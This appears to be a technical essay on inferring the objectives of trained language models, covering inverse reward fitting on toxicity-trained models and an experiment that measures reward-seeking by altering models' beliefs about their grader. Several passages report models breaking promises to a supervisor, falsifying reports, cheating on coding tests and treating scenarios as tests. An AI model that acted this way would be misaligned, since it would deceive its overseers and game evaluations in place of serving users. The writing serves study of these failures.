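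An analyst can test soft optimality by checking whether the trained model's log ratios imply equal rewards for identical text. Suppose that at some point the reference policy writes "doctor" as one token 9.9% of the time and as two tokens 0.1% of the time. If the reward depends only on the letters and both versions continue in the same way, training to the soft optimum must keep the ratio at 99 to 1, for example at 39.6% and 0.4%. If the trained model's figures are instead 39.9% and 0.1%, its log ratios imply rewards that differ by 1.39 for the same text. The annotators can't have caused this difference. A likelier explanation is that training rarely sampled the two-token version and stopped before its probability reached 0.4%.

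## Infer what a trained language model is optimising

A language model's developer may ask whether the reward used in training captures what people intended, while an auditor may ask which objective the finished model's behaviour is evidence for.

Suppose every medical prompt in training describes a serious symptom. Reward A favours recommending a doctor for serious symptoms and offering reassurance for trivial ones. Reward B always favours recommending a doctor. The two rewards give every training response the same score, so they fit the same labels and the same trained policy, but they would score responses to a prompt about a paper cut differently.

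The developer can find out which reward people have in mind by asking labellers about paper cuts, as long as the labellers judge well. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that is biased towards long responses, with no unbiased labels to check it against. Collecting more of its judgements gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Similarly, if labellers are overcautious about paper cuts, more labels will only make the developer more confident in reward B.

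The auditor can ask the model about a paper cut. Suppose the reference policy recommends a doctor half the time on every prompt, and the trained model recommends one 80% of the time for serious symptoms. If the trained model also recommends a doctor 80% of the time for paper cuts, it behaves as reward B predicts. If it recommends one only 20% of the time for paper cuts, reward A fits better.

The developer can't tell from either result which reward was used in training. Training never scored an answer about a paper cut, so the model's answer depends on how the network generalises. A model trained on reward A may still recommend a doctor for every scratch. Soft optimality doesn't help, because it describes the result of optimising a reward only on the prompts that training included.

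### Rewards recovered from trained models

Researchers have tried inverse reinforcement learning on language models whose training reward they knew. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. They then looked for a reward that scored the trained model's non-toxic responses well above the original model's toxic ones. This reward was a weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's internal representation of the text, and only the weights could change.

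The data were 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic, with 500 kept for testing. The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic comments with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. Both were slightly more accurate than the classifier that supplied the training reward. An exact copy of the training reward would have repeated the classifier's mistakes, so the recovered rewards must differ from it on some comments. The accuracy figures measure how well the rewards detect toxicity, not how closely they match the training reward.

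The method also relies on the analysts knowing what to look for. They paired non-toxic responses from the trained model with toxic ones from the original. An auditor who didn't know that training had targeted toxicity couldn't have chosen these pairs.

The recovered rewards worked for training. The original 70-million-parameter model produced toxic text 5.6% of the time. Training on the classifier reduced this to 4.2%, and training on the recovered reward reduced it to 4.1%. But when the first round of training had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model was no better than guessing, and training on it raised toxicity to 8.8%.

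Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 passes of fitting. Eight of the rewards for the smaller model classified comments about equally well but gave them different scores. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others gave large positive scores to non-toxic text. They see this variety as a strength, because each version might reflect a different human preference. But their loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the data can't distinguish penalising toxic text from favouring non-toxic text. The 60 versions also come from a single run, so their spread reflects the path of the fitting more than the full set of rewards consistent with the data.

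Bou, Patel and colleagues (*The Alignment Auditor*, 2025) estimated a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They studied seven models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they generated one continuation of about 20 tokens from the model before toxicity training and one after. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these pairs, always treating the continuation from after training as the preferred one. The reward is again linear, $R(y)=\theta^\top\phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ is the average internal representation of the text.

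This procedure is closely related to the implicit reward. Suppose an observer sees two responses to one prompt, one from the trained model $\pi$ and one from the reference policy, in random order. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y_1$ came from the trained model is

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)+\pi(y_2)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right).$$

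If $\pi$ is soft-optimal, the difference in brackets is $\big(R(y_1)-R(y_2)\big)/\beta$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward, the fit would therefore recover the outcome reward up to the temperature and the prompt constant. An auditor who can read both models' probabilities could calculate the same differences without fitting anything. The fit, however, replaces a separate number for every response with a few thousand weights, which may also predict the model's behaviour on new prompts.

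The fitted reward picked out the trained model's continuation in 75.2% of pairs for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3% for the one with 8 billion. When the training reward was for helpfulness instead, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%. No reward could reach 100% if the two versions of a model often write similar text.

### What the spread of the posterior measures

Bou and colleagues give each weight a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The data narrow this to a posterior, and a wide posterior means many rewards still fit. They summarise its width by the log determinant of its covariance matrix, which measures the volume of plausible weights on a log scale. Because they treat the weights as independent, this is the sum of the logs of the weights' posterior variances.

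On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, fitting in one round gave a log determinant of −196. Fitting in five rounds, with each round's posterior used as the next round's prior, gave −897. Accuracy on pairs hardly changed, at 76.0% and 75.2%. Bou and colleagues conclude that the sequential procedure greatly reduces non-identifiability.

The reduction looks smaller per weight. This model represents text with 2,048 numbers, with one weight for each, so a log determinant of −196 corresponds to a typical standard deviation of 0.95, and −897 to 0.80. The 8-billion-parameter model has a log determinant of −1,285, which Bou and colleagues count as better identification. But it has twice as many weights, and their typical standard deviation is 0.85, slightly larger than the smaller model's 0.80. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same posterior whether the data arrived in one round or five, so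 if both fits used the same pairs, the extra narrowing came from the approximation rather than from evidence.

The log determinant can also be low while the reward in the case that matters remains very uncertain. For example, one feature might record whether an answer recommends a doctor, with weight $\theta_1$, and another whether it does so for a serious symptom, with weight $\theta_2$. If the features always agree on the training prompts, the data determine only the sum $\theta_1+\theta_2$, say 1.39. But recommending a doctor for a paper cut earns $\theta_1$ alone. The table shows what different auditors would conclude from unlimited data if each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1.

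| Auditor's model | Reward for recommending a doctor for a paper cut | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first feature | 1.39 | 0 |
| Both features, exact posterior | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Both features, weights treated as independent | 0.69 | 0 |

In the first row, the auditor is certain of reward B because the model can't express reward A. The uncertainty in the second row is correct. The approximation in the third row, which is the same kind that Bou and colleagues use, hides the uncertainty. In all three rows, the log determinant falls without limit as data accumulate, because one well-determined direction is enough to shrink the volume to zero.

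Bou and colleagues check how uncertain the reward is for individual responses. They inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and tried to detect the affected responses. The variance of the reward detected them with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, while a toxicity score alone stayed below 0.6. The variance also had a correlation of 0.99 with a response's distance from the training data. Some of that correlation is built in, because with a linear reward the variance is a weighted squared distance. The variance is useful for flagging unusual text, but it would give no warning about paper cuts in the third row of the table.

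The fitted reward can also fail when someone optimises it. Training the original Llama model on the reward inferred after the first round of data produced fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward did. Additional data helped in this case, within the assumed family of rewards.

An auditor has to limit the family of possible objectives, because otherwise behaviour on one set of prompts implies nothing about behaviour on another. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) shows the same problem in a model of an agent whose trainer prescribes its actions in some states. The agent adjusts its bias in response and acts on the new bias in all other states. If any bias is possible, training has no value for the untrained states. The limits on objectives may be sensible, but the auditor chooses them.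 In both toxicity studies, the limits included a linear reward, features from a pretrained language model, and pairs chosen to show the effect of a known kind of training.

### Whether the model pursues the fitted reward

Optimising a reward can reproduce a model's behaviour even if no part of the model represents that reward. Even a network with random weights is soft-optimal for some reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone can't separate a goal from the rule that turns it into action. A model could also have learned many separate habits that happen to earn a high reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat in a racing game that learned to spin in circles because this scored well, although it had no concept of a reward.

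The opposing view is that a good enough fit is evidence of an objective. Bou and colleagues say that their method helps to verify what language models "are truly trying to achieve". The best argument for this view is that if a model had only separate habits, we would have little reason to expect a short formula to predict its behaviour on new kinds of prompts. A formula that does so captures some regularity that the habits share. We attribute goals to other people on much the same basis, without examining their brains.

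The strength of this argument depends on which new prompts the formula predicts. Researchers once rewarded an agent for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level of a game, and it learned to run to the right. The compact explanation that the agent is pursuing the coin predicts its behaviour correctly in new levels with the coin at the right-hand end, but fails when the coin is elsewhere. Correct predictions on new prompts therefore support a proposed objective only to the extent that rival explanations would have failed on those prompts. Retraining the original model on a recovered reward is a weaker test, because the reward can work as a training signal even if the audited model contains nothing like it.

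*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* sets a stricter standard. It uses "motivations" to mean high-level features inside a model that lie between its inputs and its choice of tokens, help determine how it generalises, and stay partly the same across environments. A fitted reward can help researchers choose what to change inside the model, but meeting this standard requires making the change and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

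### Make the grader and the developer disagree

A model may do what its users and developers want, or it may do what it expects the grader to reward. These two explanations predict the same behaviour throughout ordinary training, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished between them by changing what models believed about their grader.

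Frauen and colleagues treat questions of this kind as causal. The quantity of interest is the outcome that would follow if someone set a condition to a new value, and logged data may not reveal it if that condition always changed together with others. A simple model shows the difficulty. Let $f$ be some feature of the model's output. Let $g$ be $1$ if the model believes that the grader prefers $f$ and $-1$ if it believes the opposite, and define $d$ in the same way for the developer. Suppose that

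$$\log\frac{P(f)}{1-P(f)}=c+w_G\,g+w_D\,d.$$

In ordinary data $g$ and $d$ are equal, so behaviour depends only on the sum $w_G+w_D$ and can't show how much weight the model gives to each. If one copy of the model believes that $g=1$ and $d=-1$, and another believes the reverse, the baseline $c$ cancels and the difference between their log odds is $2(w_G-w_D)$.

To create such copies, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what each party preferred. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of building lists in Python and users preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each set of preferences used about 4,600 documents per party. The documents never showed an AI system acting on the preferences, because a model could have imitated it. Stating the preferences in the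 prompt would have been easier, but a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated such a contrast as a test and submitted the code users preferred.

The documents need to contrast the parties' preferences. In preliminary experiments, they described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that the others agreed. For example, when the documents stated that European law required a coding style, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership must want it too. Changing $g$ in the formula had therefore also changed $d$.

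Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, as the original model had. Højmark and colleagues think the training to please users was too weak to overcome this tendency.

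They then applied the method to four checkpoints from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, using three neutral features of coding style and 14 sets of tasks. Later checkpoints favoured the grader more strongly over each of the other three. When the documents set those three against each other, the gaps changed little between checkpoints. The trend was clear on the short Python tasks but mixed on some longer ones.

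In the most striking experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents for one copy of the model said that the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the documents for the other copy said the reverse. The last column gives the difference in log odds.

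| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In the simple model, the late checkpoint's weight on the grader is 2.1 higher than its weight on the leadership, compared with 0.4 higher for the early checkpoint. Before it learned anything from the documents, the late checkpoint already broke nearly as many promises as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded completion. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

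Højmark and colleagues also examined models that had learned to cheat on coding tests when other researchers trained them. On one style feature, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Meinke, a co-author, stresses that cheating and reward-seeking are different. A model that doesn't cheat because it expects the grader to notice is seeking reward, even though it behaves as intended.

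The results depend on the documents changing the intended beliefs and little else. A later checkpoint might also absorb documents more thoroughly, which would enlarge every gap in proportion. The small gaps between the other parties don't rule this out, because gaps near zero would stay near zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, but none adequately explained the trend. OpenAI also provides independent evidence from o3, whose reasoning about "meta" aspects of a scenario increased during the same kind of training.

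It is less clear how far the result extends to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues needed many adjustments to get reliable measurements, so they warn that a null result on a new model could be caused by the set-up.

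The experiment shows that beliefs about the grader cause some of the behaviour, which a fitted reward does not show. But it does not distinguish a model that treats the grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. There is also early evidence from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

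### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training can make a trait more common even if nobody rewards it, provided the trait tends to accompany high-scoring responses. For a soft-optimal policy, a small increase in $1/\beta$ changes the average level of any trait $s$ in proportion to $\operatorname{Cov}(s,R)$, the covariance between the trait and the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulated policy. With the same reward throughout, a trait spread when it was positively correlated with good actions and declined when the correlation was negative. The training reward alone is therefore not enough to predict which traits a model will acquire.

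In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To see why this might happen, suppose 1,000 training episodes are split across ten environments. A habit that helps in only one environment can be reinforced in about 100 episodes, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000. With a single environment, both could be reinforced in every episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies in every context.

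In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at first, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on log-log axes. Reward-seeking dominates only if it helps in most environments. Varied training also favours other widely useful skills, such as arithmetic.

This complicates the usual remedy for ambiguous training data, which is to add more kinds of prompts. Adding prompts about paper cuts would distinguish reward A from reward B. But if the grader judges paper cuts correctly, those prompts wouldn't distinguish a model optimising for good medical advice from one optimising for a high score. Cases in which the grader is wrong would distinguish them, but training on those cases would reward the model for following the grader, so they are more useful as tests.
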